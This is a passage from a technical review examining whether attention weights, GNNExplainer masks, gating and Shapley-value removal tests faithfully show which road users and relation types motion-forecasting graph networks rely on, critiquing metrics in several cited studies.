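The test also doesn't show whether the more important type gets the larger weight. Suppose that, across several runs, the weight on shared actors rises from 0.6 to 0.9 while their share of the gradient rises from 0.1 to 0.4. Tau would be 1, even though shared actors have the larger weight and the smaller share of the gradient in every run. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure captures "consistency, not necessarily correctness".

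They also put all the weight on one meta-path or divided it equally. On ACM and DBLP, using only the better meta-path worked nearly as well as the learned weights, but using only the other did much worse. On IMDB, the version of HAN with fixed neighbour weights had learned to put nearly all its weight on one meta-path, but dividing the weight equally gave better predictions. This combination of dataset and model also had the highest correlation, 0.86. The weights could therefore be a good guide to what the model used even when different weights would have improved its predictions.

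### Three measures of how much a type matters

A relation type's weight in one scene is the easiest quantity to obtain. One can also remove the type from a trained model and measure how much the forecasts change or how much worse they become, or train a new model without the type and compare its error with the original's.

Suppose a model forecasts how many metres ahead of or behind its expected position a car will be. A green light adds 4 metres and a red light subtracts 4. A clear crossing adds 2 metres and an occupied one subtracts 2. The lane nodes contain the colour of the light, but the car ahead gives the same information by moving off or braking. Only the pedestrian nodes show whether the crossing is occupied. All four combinations of light and crossing are equally common. The model multiplies each type's weight by a one-number summary and adds the results, which gives a perfect forecast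 every time. (The numbers are made up.)

| Type | Weight | Summary | Weight × summary | Error after removal from the trained model | Error after retraining without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 0.5 | ±2 | ±1 | 1 m | 0 m |
| Lanes | 0.3 | ±10 | ±3 | 3 m | 0 m |
| Pedestrians | 0.2 | ±10 | ±2 | 2 m | 2 m |

(Removal here means setting a type's summary to zero and leaving the weights as they are.)

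Vehicles have the largest weight, but removing lanes harms the trained model most because the lane summary is larger. A model retrained without lanes would perform just as well, since it could learn to rely on the car ahead. Pedestrians have the smallest weight, but they are the only type the model can't learn to do without.

Pedestrians would rank last in Wang and colleagues' comparison, which is based on how well a model performs with each type alone. A model with only pedestrians would miss by 4 metres, and one with only vehicles or only lanes would miss by 2.

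An engineer who wants to know why a particular model forecast a stop should remove the relation type from that model without retraining it. Retraining without the type produces a different model, so it is the right way to test whether the next model needs that type of input.

When Carrasco Limeros and colleagues hid all surrounding agents from the trained XHGP model, its minADE over five paths rose from 1.27 to 1.38 metres. Hiding all lanes raised it to 2.72 metres. XHGP's decoder chooses routes through the lanes, so a scene without lanes is probably unlike anything in its training data. A model trained without lanes might do considerably better.

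Jiang and colleagues found such a recovery when they removed nodes instead of whole types. On IMDB, keeping only the nodes with the largest gradients clearly lowered the performance of the model with fixed neighbour weights. Retraining on the reduced network restored most of the lost performance, and the retrained model sometimes did better than the original when they had removed a moderate to large share of the nodes.

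### Removing connection types from a forecasting model

Demmler and colleagues retrained their forecasting model without various types of connection. In the table, "agent" means an agent at one observed moment. The last of the four types sends information about an agent's whole past path back to the separate moments. The error is the distance between the end of the true path and the nearest of six predicted endpoints, plus a penalty of $(1-c)^2$, where $c$ is the model's confidence in that prediction. For the complete model, the distance is 1.60 metres and the penalty is 0.63.

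| Connection types removed before retraining | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 2.23 |
| Agent to lane | 2.26 |
| Agent to agent | 2.27 |
| Whole path to separate moments | 2.26 |
| Agent to lane and lane to agent | 2.30 |
| All except lane to agent | 2.31 |
| All four | 2.39 |

Removing a single type raised the error by only 0.03 or 0.04, whereas removing all four raised it by 0.16. This can happen when one type can substitute for another. In the made-up example, retraining without vehicles or without lanes does not raise the error, but retraining without both raises it to 4 metres. Real traffic has similar overlaps. Nearby cars show roughly where the lanes run. If agents have no direct connections to each other, information about one car can still reach another through a lane node close to both.

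But the table doesn't include the effect of removing lane-to-agent connections alone, which may be the largest of the four. Information that agents send to lanes can return to agents only through lane-to-agent connections, so removing these also stops agent-to-lane connections from affecting the forecast. Removing lane-to-agent connections alone should therefore cause about the same loss as removing both, 0.07. The four separate losses would then add up to 0.17, close to the joint loss of 0.16, so the total doesn't demonstrate substitution.

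Comparing particular rows gives better evidence. If agent-to-lane connections are already missing, removing lane-to-agent connections raises the error by 0.04, from 2.26 to 2.30. If the other two types are also missing, removing them raises it by 0.08, from 2.31 to 2.39. Losing the map information raises the error twice as much when the model has fewer alternatives, as one would expect if the types partly substitute for each other.

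The remaining three types don't fit this pattern. The losses from removing each one separately add up to 0.10, but removing all three together lowers the score by only 0.08. Some connections may be useful mainly in combination with others, which has the opposite effect from substitution. Chance could also explain this difference, since the table gives a single score for each version and doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs.

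The model also uses the map in its refinement stage, which compares every predicted path with nearby lanes. Demmler and colleagues left this stage unchanged. The error is 2.39 with the refinement stage but none of the four connection types, and 2.52 with all four types but no refinement stage. The small losses in the table therefore don't mean that the model could do without the map.

Demmler and colleagues' model has no separate type weights to compare with these losses. One could add up the attention weights on all connections of a type, but the total could be large even if retraining without that type caused only a small loss. For example, agent-to-agent connections might have large weights in the complete model even though a model trained without them has an error only 0.04 higher.

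## Does attention over road users show what a motion forecast relied on?

Developers of forecasting models often say that attention over road users shows what a forecast relied on, but they seldom check by removing the road users with large attention weights. XHGP's developers came closest when they removed the connections with large weights, which changed the forecast in 57% of scenes. That figure is hard to interpret because they didn't say how big a change had to be to count, and didn't remove the same number of connections at random for comparison. Other developers show scenes in which the weights look sensible, or train the weights to match human intuition. Either can make an explanation plausible without making it faithful. One newer design excludes some road users from the attention average, which is better evidence of what the forecast can't have used than of what it did use.

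### GNNExplainer as a second opinion

*GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) proposed explaining a single prediction of any trained graph network by finding a small part of the graph that is enough to preserve the prediction. The method gives each connection a number between 0 and 1, and these numbers together form a mask. It runs the network with every connection scaled by its number, then adjusts the mask while the network's own parameters stay fixed. The aim is to keep the original prediction probable, make the mask small, and push each number towards 0 or 1.

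XHGP predicts paths instead of classes, so Carrasco Limeros and colleagues replaced the probability of a class with the distance between two forecasts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{dist}(\hat y, y_{M,F}) + a_1 \lVert M \rVert_1 + a_2 H(M) + b_1 \lVert F \rVert_1 + b_2 H(F)$$

Here $\hat y$ is the original forecast and $y_{M,F}$ is the forecast with the masks applied. $M$ is the mask over connections, and $F$ is a similar mask over node features. The terms $\lVert M \rVert_1$ and $\lVert F \rVert_1$ add up the values in each mask, and the entropy $H$ is largest when those values are near 0.5. The constants $a_1$ to $b_2$ weight the terms. The team usually explained only the most probable of XHGP's ten paths.

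GNNExplainer has some advantages over attention weights because it tests changes to the network's input graph and can explain different outputs separately. Ying and colleagues objected that a connection has the same attention weight for every node's prediction, even though it may matter to one node and not to another. XHGP's maps concern a single focal agent, but the objection still applies because its ten paths share one set of weights.

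For a car at a T-junction, an attention map would have been identical for two predicted paths, but GNNExplainer rated different interactions as important for each. For the right turn, it rated the interaction with pedestrians crossing the road highest. For a less likely path straight ahead, the surrounding cars became more important, followed by people on the pavement.

GNNExplainer's test results don't establish it as a standard for judging attention. Ying's team tested it on artificial graphs, one of which consisted of a random graph with 80 house-shaped groups of five nodes attached. The task was to predict each node's position in a house, if it belonged to one, and the house counted as the correct explanation. Over four such datasets, GNNExplainer identified the right connections 17.1% more accurately on average than the alternatives, which included attention. But the attention weights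 came from a separately trained network, so the two methods were explaining different models. Ying's team also assumed that each network had used the structures it was supposed to use, such as the houses.

### What XHGP's weights picked out

Carrasco Limeros and colleagues compare attention weights at successive moments with GNNExplainer's masks in a city-centre scene full of pedestrians, moving cars and parked cars. The focal agent drives straight towards a junction where it intends to turn right, and stops at a pedestrian crossing. The team judged by eye that both methods highlighted similar interactions, though GNNExplainer seemed more sensitive to all of the focal agent's connections.

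We should expect some agreement between the attention weights and the mask. If the mask scales value vectors that the attention weights have already multiplied, masking a connection with a tiny weight removes little. A correlation over many scenes would show how far the agreement goes beyond this effect, but the paper doesn't report one.

Across the nuScenes validation data, the team found that lanes were the most influential nodes. For the most probable path, the most influential connections were pedestrian-to-vehicle and vehicle-to-vehicle. The team doesn't explain how it calculated this ranking, or whether it used attention weights or GNNExplainer. The method matters because the object weights of $n$ neighbours of one type always average $1/n$. Ranking relation types by average object weight would therefore favour those with few neighbours per node, regardless of what the model had learned.

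The result for lanes agrees with the masking experiment, in which hiding the lanes more than doubled the error. The result for connections is harder to reconcile with that experiment, since hiding all surrounding agents raised the error by only 9%. Both findings could still be true. Hiding a lane removes the node itself, which the decoder uses directly, as well as its connections. The team also suggests that an agent's past movement and the road are enough to predict most paths, and that nuScenes has too few scenes in which interactions are crucial.

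More surprisingly, XHGP attended strongly to people and vehicles that took no real part in the traffic and "merely indicate the limits of the road". The model's lane nodes contain only centre lines, so the team thought it might be using people on the pavement to work out where the road ended.

If that is right, a thick line to a bystander is faithful, and a viewer who thinks it means the model expects the person to step out has misread it. But XHGP would also put weight on bystanders if they were irrelevant, because it has to assign its weights to something even when nobody nearby matters.

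Deleting the people on the pavement from the input would help to decide between these explanations. If the model uses them to locate the edge of the road, its predicted paths should drift towards the edge or spread out without them. One could also retrain XHGP with road boundaries in its map and see whether the weights on bystanders fall. Demmler and colleagues include the distance to lane markings in their lane nodes, so their model should rely less on bystanders to locate the edge.

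### Removing the connections that attention flagged

The XHGP paper also scores both methods numerically. It calls a connection important if its value is at least 0.8, and makes two changes to each scene's graph. One removes the important connections, and the other removes everything else. If $y_i$ is the original forecast for scene $i$, the scores over $N$ scenes are

$$\text{Fidelity}^{+} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(1 - \mathbb{1}\big[y_i^{\text{without}} = y_i\big]\Big), \qquad \text{Fidelity}^{-} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(1 - \mathbb{1}\big[y_i^{\text{only}} = y_i\big]\Big)$$

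The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the two forecasts are equal and 0 if they aren't, so each score is the share of scenes in which the forecast changed. A good explanation should have a high Fidelity+, because removing the important connections should change the forecast, and a low Fidelity−, because those connections alone should be enough to produce the same forecast. Sparsity is the average share of connections that a method does not mark as important.

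| Score | Attention | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast changed without the flagged connections (Fidelity+) | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Forecast changed with only the flagged connections (Fidelity−) | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Share of connections not flagged (sparsity) | 0.64 | 0.81 |

Carrasco Limeros and colleagues describe the two methods' scores as similar. Attention scores higher on Fidelity+, but it flagged 36% of the connections and GNNExplainer only 19%, and removing more connections will usually change more forecasts. Suppose every additional connection removed has the same chance of changing the forecast. Removing the 19% that GNNExplainer flagged left 53% of forecasts unchanged, so removing 36% would leave $0.53^{36/19}$, or about 30%, unchanged. GNNExplainer's Fidelity+ would then be about 0.70, well above attention's 0.57. The assumption is crude, since the most important connections may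 already be among the first 19%, but on this estimate the ranking could reverse. Comparing the methods at equal sparsity would avoid the problem.

The lack of a random baseline is a larger gap. If removing a randomly chosen 36% of connections also changed 57% of forecasts, the weights would give no information about which connections matter. Serrano and Smith included a random comparison when they erased weights in text classifiers, and it changed how their results can be interpreted.

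The equality test is also hard to apply to paths. It comes from classification, where two predictions are either the same class or not. A path in XHGP has twelve points with continuous coordinates, so almost any change to the input will move it slightly, and the paper gives no tolerance for counting two paths as equal. Suppose that removing connections moves the forecast by 0.05, 0.4 and 3 metres in three scenes. Fidelity+ is 1 if any difference counts, 0.67 with a tolerance of 0.1 metres and 0.33 with a tolerance of 1 metre. Whatever the tolerance, a shift just above it counts as much as a shift into another lane.

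XHGP's decoder also samples routes and random vectors, so two runs on the same scene can differ unless the random numbers are fixed. If they were not fixed, and a forecast counted as unchanged only when it was exactly equal to the original, Fidelity+ would be close to 1 for both methods. The actual scores imply either that the comparison allowed some tolerance, or that the random numbers were fixed and removal had no effect in many scenes, perhaps because no connection had reached 0.8. Explaining only the most probable path is a further complication, because if two paths have probabilities of 0.31 and 0.30, a tiny change can swap their order. The forecast being explained then jumps from one route to another although the ten paths have hardly moved.

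The threshold is also a poor fit for attention weights. The object weights of neighbours with the same relation type sum to 1, so at most one of them can reach 0.8, and a neighbour alone in its group gets 1.0 whatever its score. For this rule to flag 36% of connections, groups would have to average fewer than three members. Many connections would then count as important only because they were alone in their group. Multiplying by the type weights would leave even fewer connections above 0.8. The researchers may have rescaled the weights first, but the paper doesn't give a procedure for attention.

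Fidelity− is of little use for comparing the methods, because both are near the worst possible score. GNNExplainer's poor score is odd, because it searches for a set of connections that preserves the forecast. One likely cause is the cut-off, since the test deletes a connection with a mask value of 0.7 even though that connection still passes on most of its information during the search. A strict definition of equality would also worsen the score. Still, by the paper's own standard, the flagged connections were almost never enough to reproduce the forecast. A viewer who sees only the thickest lines on an XHGP map is therefore missing something that the forecast depended on.

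The team also tested dependence more directly by editing a few scenes by hand. In one scene, they rerouted a bicycle across the focal agent's path and deleted the vehicle ahead. Eight of the ten predicted paths slowed sharply, and the other two turned right. When the team left the vehicle ahead in place, the paths were less cautious and followed it. In another scene, they put a stationary vehicle in front of the focal agent, and most of the paths turned right instead of going straight on. These forecasts depended on the added or altered road users. The published pictures of these scenes don't show attention weights, so readers can't tell whether the bicycle and the stationary vehicle had large ones.

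### A car waiting for two pedestrians

Demmler and colleagues make their case for attention with one scene from Argoverse 2, a public dataset of 250,000 short recordings from US cities. A car waits while two pedestrians cross the road. In the most confident forecast, the car waits for them to clear the road and then accelerates slowly, much as the real car did. It accelerates harder in the less likely forecasts.

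The pedestrians have large weights in the attention map. The largest belongs to the slower one on the right, who is directly in the car's path and will leave it last. Demmler's team writes that these weights verify that "the car is paying attention to the pedestrians" and indicate that the forecast takes the pedestrian into account.

The wording conflates the driver, who presumably watched the pedestrians, with the model, whose dependence on them is in question. The conclusion is in one sense trivial, because softmax gives every connected agent some weight. The car was already waiting during the five seconds the model receives as input, and that past movement also reaches the final stages directly, so the model might predict a slow start even on an empty road. Removing the pedestrians from the input would test this, but Demmler's team only removed types of connection and retrained the model,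 which doesn't show what a single forecast relied on.

The hard-accelerating forecasts come from the same encoded scene, with the same attention weights, as the forecast in which the vehicle waits. Those weights therefore can't explain why the model ranked waiting higher.

A single chosen scene can show that the model sometimes gives its largest weight to the pedestrian a careful driver would watch, but not how often it does so. If the weights were arbitrary and each car had five neighbours, the most relevant neighbour would still get the largest weight in a fifth of scenes, so someone looking through 50 crossings would find about ten scenes that looked convincing. A single scene is better suited to refuting a general claim. If deleting the pedestrian with the largest weight left the forecast unchanged, this would show that a large weight doesn't guarantee influence.

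### Reading weights between pedestrians

Researchers still use attention maps in this way. *VISTA* (Da Silva Martins, Aldea and Le Hégarat-Mascle, November 2025) presents a model that forecasts the paths of pedestrians in a crowd. The model first predicts where each person is heading, then builds all the paths together, one step at a time. At each step, an attention layer combines information from everyone in the scene. Its weights form a table in which row $i$, column $j$ gives the weight of person $j$ in the update for person $i$.

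The researchers interpret several of these tables. In a scene filmed from a drone, persons 1 and 3 walk side by side and have large weights in each other's rows, which the researchers take as a sign that the two form a group. Person 2 has a large weight in person 0's row, which they attribute to person 2's speed. In a dense crowd at the Festival of Lights in Lyon, seven people's weights on two neighbours drop after four or five steps, and the two then veer off to the right. The researchers say the model has inferred that the two are leaving. They conclude that the changing weights provide "a clear rationale for each prediction".

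These interpretations are plausible, but it would be easy to explain different weights too, so they don't test whether the weights show what the forecast relied on. For example, if person 2 had a small weight in person 0's row, one could say that person 2 was moving away too fast to matter.

VISTA's step-by-step design creates another problem, because the model adds each predicted position to the person's path and encodes the path again before the next step. If a neighbour makes person 2 swerve at step 3, the swerve is part of person 2's own history at step 4. Person 2's large weight in their own row at step 12 can therefore include other people's earlier influence, although the researchers read it as a sign that person 2 proceeds independently. The layer also has eight heads, and the paper doesn't say how the researchers reduced the eight sets of weights to one table.

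Da Silva Martins and colleagues have evidence that the attention layer as a whole is useful. When they added it to a simpler version of the model, the average error of the best path fell from 8.55 to 8.12 pixels, and the rate of predicted collisions fell from 4.28% to 2.10%. They also cite the collision rate as evidence that the maps capture people's influence on each other. But the collision rate depends only on the predicted paths, so it would be the same for a model whose value vectors made up for misleading attention weights. Replacing the learned weights with equal ones would be a first check on whether the weights themselves matter.

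### Training the weights to agree with people

Attention maps of traffic often don't look sensible, and some developers have tried to fix this during training. *TPK* (Baden, Abouelazm and colleagues, 2025) starts from a scene in which HPTR, an existing forecasting transformer, gives a large weight to a vehicle far behind the focal agent and very little to the one in front. The team added an attention layer over surrounding agents at the end of the encoder, with separate versions for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and guided its weights with a rule about which agents should matter.

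The rule, called DG-SFM, gives each agent an egg-shaped personal space that stretches in its direction of travel. A neighbour scores highly if it is inside the focal agent's space, or if the focal agent is quickly entering the neighbour's space. The rule measures this entry by moving both agents forward at their current velocities for one second and calculating how much the overlap has grown. A car approaching fast from behind the focal agent gets a high score, while a parked car behind it gets a low one. A softmax turns the scores into prior weights $\beta_{ij}$ that sum to 1.

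The team tried two ways of combining the prior with the learned weights $\alpha_{ij}$. One multiplies them and rescales the results to sum to 1. The other uses a gate $g_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, which the network computes for each neighbour, and then rescales:

$$\alpha_{ij}^{\text{combined}} \propto g_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij} + (1 - g_{ij})\,\beta_{ij}$$

With the gate, training also penalizes combined weights that diverge from the prior, since the network could otherwise set every gate to 1 and the prior would have no influence. Suppose the learned weights are 0.1 for the car in front and 0.9 for the car behind, and the prior weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Multiplying them and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives 0.31 and 0.69, so the car behind still has the larger weight. A gate of 0.25 for both cars gives 0.63 and 0.38, so the map looks right, with more weight on the car in front.

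Baden's team evaluated interpretability by measuring the average gap between the attention weights and the prior in each forecast, then correlating that gap with the forecast's error.

| Model | Rule used for comparison | Correlation of gap with error |
|---|---|---|
| No prior in training | older rule for pedestrians | 0.03 |
| No prior in training | DG-SFM | 0.13 |
| Prior by multiplication | older rule for pedestrians | 0.14 |
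| Prior by gate | older rule for pedestrians | 0.22 |
| Prior by gate | DG-SFM | 0.23 |
| Prior by gate | distance only | −0.13 |
| Final model, prior by gate | DG-SFM | 0.12 |

(The final model also restricts its forecasts to physically possible movements.)

Baden and colleagues take a positive correlation as a sign that the model tends to be wrong when its attention departs from human reasoning, and suggest using a large gap as a warning. That could be useful even if the weights weren't faithful, but the relationship is weak. A correlation of 0.23 accounts for about 5% of the variation in error. The final model's 0.12 accounts for little more than 1%, and is no higher than the 0.13 for the model never trained on the prior. For each method, the team chose whichever of the learned or combined weights correlated more strongly, which tends to inflate the figures.

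The gap also depends on how crowded the scene is. Two sets of weights that each sum to 1 can differ by at most 2 in total, so the average gap per neighbour can be as large as 1 with two neighbours but no more than 0.1 with twenty. If errors also vary with crowding, there would be some correlation between the gap and the errors even if the weights did not contribute to the errors.

None of this measures faithfulness. The training penalty pushes the layer's map to agree with a formula for human intuition in every scene, including those where the forecast depends on something else. The combined weights multiply the value vectors, so they are part of the computation, but the model can offset a small weight on the car behind by giving that car a long value vector. The earlier layers, which the team deliberately left unconstrained, can also mix information about the car behind into the vector of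 the car in front.

The accuracy figures don't show how much the forecasts use the new layer either. Retrained without the layer, HPTR had a minADE over six paths of 0.82 metres, and adding the layer with the gated prior left the error unchanged. The final model's error was 0.90 metres, and the team attributes almost all of the increase to the restriction to possible movements. Removing the car in front and the car behind, one at a time, would show whether the corrected map describes the model better than the original map, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

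### Gates from a learned causal graph

Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues (2024), in *Curb Your Attention*, went further and let their model, CRiTIC, switch off the connection between two agents. A separate network looks at all the agents' encodings and gives each ordered pair a value between 0 and 1 for whether one affects the other. These values act as gates $g_{ij}$ in the encoder's attention layers:

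$$c_i = \sum_j g_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}\,v_j + \kappa \sum_j (1 - g_{ij})\,\alpha_{ij}\,\varepsilon_j$$

Here $v_j$ is a normalized value vector and $\varepsilon_j$ is random noise. During training, a neighbour with a closed gate contributes noise, which pushes the model to open the gates of neighbours the forecast needs. A penalty on the number of open gates keeps it from opening them all. After training, $\kappa$ is 0 and a threshold makes every gate fully open or fully closed.

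The gates act after the softmax, and the model doesn't rescale the remaining weights. If three neighbours have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the gate for the second is closed, the other two keep their weights of 0.5 and 0.2. The model can therefore exclude all of an agent's neighbours, which XHGP's softmax can't do.

The researchers use "causal" in the narrow sense of Granger causality, in which one agent causes another's movement if its past helps predict the other's future better than the other's own past does alone. A car that reliably brakes at the same time as the focal agent, because both drivers see the same red light, could pass such a purely statistical test without influencing the focal agent.

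Ahmadi and colleagues tested the model on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, using labels that Sun and colleagues had collected from people who marked which agents influenced the self-driving car. They deleted every agent marked as non-causal and measured how much the error in each scene changed, up or down.

| Model | minADE before deletion (m) | Average change (m) | Change relative to minADE |
|---|---|---|---|
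| Wayformer | 0.393 | 0.101 | 25.7% |
| MTR, on which CRiTIC builds | 0.339 | 0.073 | 21.5% |
| CRiTIC, 20% of gates open | 0.362 | 0.058 | 16.0% |
| CRiTIC, 4% of gates open | 0.389 | 0.039 | 9.9% |

The paper reports this as an improvement of up to 54% over the next best model. Part of that improvement comes from dividing the change by CRiTIC's larger error. Measured in metres, the change fell by 47%, which is still a large reduction. The version with the fewest open gates was also less accurate than MTR here, although CRiTIC matched MTR on Waymo's standard benchmark, with errors of 0.603 and 0.605 metres.

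Ahmadi's team acknowledges that robustness alone is a poor goal, because a model that ignores all other agents would score 100%. If closing every gate makes the forecast completely insensitive to other agents, no information about them can be bypassing the gates. Fully closed gates would then be a faithful explanation, reliably showing that the forecast didn't use the other agents, which no set of softmax weights can show.

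A single closed gate between an agent and the focal agent does not rule out influence. The agent may have an open gate to a third car, which passes the information on to the focal agent in the next layer. The network that sets the gates also takes every agent as input, so deleting a "non-causal" agent can open or close gates between the others. An open gate only permits influence, and the amount depends on the attention weight, the value vector and all later computation.

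The deletion test used people's labels to choose which agents to delete, so it doesn't check the gates. A test of faithfulness would delete the agents with closed gates and see whether the forecast stays the same, then delete those with open gates and see whether it changes. The paper instead compares the gates with the labels, which measures plausibility. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.373, where 1 would mean that the gates ranked every causal agent above every non-causal one. Random gates would score about the share of agents that people had marked as causal, but the paper doesn't give that share. A score of 0.373 would be well above chance if the share were 10%, but only slightly above it if the share were 35%.

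CRiTIC remained more robust than the other models even when the researchers opened all its gates after training, so closed gates can't explain its robustness in that case. The researchers suspect that training with the gates had led the model to put more ordinary attention weight on the agents the gates selected. If so, gating would have made the attention weights more informative as a by-product. One could test this by comparing the weights with the gates in the fully open model, then deleting the agents on which the two disagree.

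## Which road users do motion forecasts depend on when tested by removal?

The road users that a forecast depends on vary greatly between models and datasets. In 2021, several leading models forecast ordinary traffic just as accurately with all surrounding road users removed. Other models change their forecasts when researchers remove only the people and vehicles that the driver had no reason to react to. One team trained the same model five times, and the five copies agreed about as often as they would by chance on which surrounding road users made a forecast more accurate.

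All these findings come from removing inputs. Two of the main studies do this to compute Shapley values, because deleting one agent at a time can miss agents that the model uses.

### Sharing an effect between two pedestrians

Suppose a model predicts where a car will stop, and two pedestrians are on the crossing ahead. With one or both of them in the input, the predicted stop is 4 metres earlier than on an empty road. Deleting just one of them doesn't change the prediction, because the other is still there.

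The Shapley value instead averages over the two orders in which the pedestrians could arrive on the empty road.

| Order | Change when A arrives | Change when B arrives |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 4 m | 0 m |
| B, then A | 0 m | 4 m |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2 m | 2 m |

The two values add up to 4 metres, the effect of both pedestrians together. In general, if $N$ is the set of $n$ agents and $v(S)$ is the measured quantity when only the agents in $S$ are present, agent $i$ has the value

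$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the agents in $S$ come before $i$. With 20 agents, the exact calculation requires running the model on over a million subsets, so researchers usually sample random orders instead.

A Shapley value of 2 doesn't show that either pedestrian alone would have been enough. If each moved the stop by 2 metres regardless of the other, each would also have a value of 2, but deleting one would then move the forecast by 2 metres. It therefore helps to have both the Shapley value and the effect of deleting each pedestrian.

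The result also depends on what $v$ measures, which in the example is the position of the predicted stop. If $v$ were the forecast's error instead, each pedestrian's value would be −2 metres if the car really stopped at the earlier point, and +2 metres if it stopped where the model would have predicted on an empty road. The forecast depends on the pedestrians to the same extent in both cases.

### Models that did as well without neighbours

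Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, used forecast error as their measure. They tested three leading models of the time (Social-STGCNN, PECNet and Trajectron++) and their own variant, Trajectron++Edge, which learns a separate connection for each neighbour. To remove a neighbour, they cut its connection to the focal agent. To remove the focal agent's own past, they replaced it with the past of a stationary agent.

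For each scene, the researchers took the Shapley value of the most helpful neighbour, then averaged these values over scenes. On three standard benchmarks, the average was close to zero. A random agent added from another moment or scene contributed almost exactly as much as the real neighbours. The focal agent's own past accounted for nearly all of the models' accuracy.

Basketball gave a different result. The table shows minADE with and without neighbours. (Units differ between datasets, so only the two numbers in a row are comparable.)

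| Model | Dataset | With neighbours | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social-STGCNN | ETH-UCY, pedestrians | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| PECNet | Stanford campus, filmed by drone | 9.29 | 9.28 |
| Trajectron++ | nuScenes | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Trajectron++Edge | nuScenes | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| PECNet | SportVU, basketball | 7.95 | 9.78 |
| Trajectron++ | SportVU, basketball | 4.86 | 6.62 |
| Trajectron++Edge | SportVU, basketball | 4.78 | 7.49 |

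So these models can learn to use neighbours when doing so improves their forecasts. In one counter-attack, three players and the ball improved the forecast, and the focal player's own past contributed relatively little. *FlowMoP* (2026) reports a similar pattern in other team-sport data. Its forecasts spread widely without neighbours, and going from three neighbours to ten added little, which suggests that a few nearby players supply most of the useful information.

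The past dominates on the road benchmarks partly because of the test method. Replacing a moving car's past with a stationary one will ruin almost any forecast, whereas deleting one neighbour is a mild change. The comparison in the table avoids this problem because it leaves the past unchanged, and it still shows no benefit from neighbours.

Makansi and colleagues caution that a Shapley value near zero doesn't prove that the real agents had no influence on each other, because the model may have failed to learn an influence that exists.

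### Deleting everyone the driver could ignore

Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, had people label which agents mattered in scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Ahmadi and colleagues later used the same labels to test CRiTIC. One reason for using people was that when two pedestrians both block a car, removing only one of them has no effect.

Five people labelled each 20-second scene. They marked every car, cyclist or pedestrian whose presence would influence a human driver in any way, and included doubtful cases. An agent counted as causal if at least one of the five had marked it. Even so, only 13% of the agents in a scene were causal on average. Causal agents were an average of 28 metres from the recording car, compared with 49 metres for all agents.

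The researchers then deleted all the non-causal agents and forecast the recording car's path again. If the labels are right, the car would have taken the same path without those agents, so a model that had learned what drivers respond to should give the same forecast.

| Model | minADE before | minADE after | Average size of the change per scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 m | 0.395 m | 0.141 m (38%) |
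| SceneTransformer | 0.250 m | 0.265 m | 0.067 m (27%) |
| Wayformer | 0.393 m | 0.406 m | 0.101 m (26%) |

Across these and three other versions of the models, the average size of the change was 25% to 38% of the original error. This figure counts both increases and decreases in error. If deletion adds 0.2 metres to the error in one scene and takes 0.2 metres off in another, the average size of the change is 0.2 metres, but the average error stays the same. The average error rose by only 2% to 8%, because deletion improved many forecasts. With MultiPath++, for example, it reduced the error in 43% of scenes.

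The effect of deletion also depends on how many agents are deleted. Averaged over the six versions, deleting the causal agents changed the error by 0.145 metres, and deleting all the non-causal agents changed it by 0.131 metres. When the researchers deleted only as many non-causal agents as there were causal ones, the error changed by 0.051 metres. The models therefore depended more, on average, on a causal agent than on a non-causal one, and the non-causal agents had a large combined effect because there were so many of them.

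Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, object that the labels miss indirect influence. Roelofs and colleagues expected labellers to mark only the car directly ahead in a queue, for example, and not to reason about how the first car's braking could eventually affect the driver. Rahimi and colleagues also simulated walking pedestrians and replayed scenes without certain people to see what the focal agent actually did. The agent often changed its path when they removed more than two people who had no effect individually. Some of the changed forecasts in the Waymo test may therefore have been correct responses to a changed scene.

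Rahimi and colleagues tested six models in a simulator and found that removing a single non-causal person hardly changed the forecasts. When they removed a causal person, the forecasts usually changed too little, especially if that person's influence was indirect. They conclude that underestimating the influence of causal people is the bigger weakness. Their results for non-causal people are less informative, because a model that ignored everybody would also pass that part of the test.

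Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, used the Waymo labels in a harder test. They trained four transformer models without the scenes that had the most non-causal agents, then tested them on those scenes with the non-causal agents deleted. The models' minADE was 23% to 35% higher than on ordinary scenes. But it also rose by 6% for a simple model that receives only the focal agent's past, which deletion can't affect, so the held-out scenes must be harder. It isn't clear how much to subtract for this, because in metres the simple model's error rose by 0.31, more than Wayformer's 0.21. Running each model on the same scenes before and after deletion would separate the effect of deletion from the effect of harder scenes.

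### Agents that help and agents that harm

Jost and colleagues computed Shapley values for individual agents in more recent models. Like Makansi's team, they mostly measured error by the negative log-likelihood, which is low when the forecast gave the true path a high probability. They call agents that improve this score "Super Agents" and those that worsen it "Confounding Agents". They then reran each model with only the helpful agents, and with none.

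| Model | Dataset | All agents | Only helpful agents | No surrounding agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | nuScenes | 1.053 | 0.961 | 1.116 |
| LAformer | nuScenes | 0.948 | 0.882 | 1.024 |
| MTR | Waymo | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.893 |
| EDA | Waymo | 0.673 | 0.667 | 0.841 |
| BeTop | Waymo, pairs of agents | 0.988 | 0.912 | 1.221 |

(The figures are minADE in metres, over ten paths for nuScenes. The two datasets have different scoring rules.)

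For QEANet, the helpful agents reduce the error by 0.155 metres, but adding the others raises it by 0.092 metres, which cancels more than half of the benefit. For MTR and EDA, the other agents raise the error by only 0.005 and 0.006 metres, so the near-cancellation that Jost and colleagues emphasize isn't a general feature of forecasting models. Harmful agents affected QEANet's forecasts much more in validation scenes than in training scenes, which suggests that the model had memorized accidental patterns.

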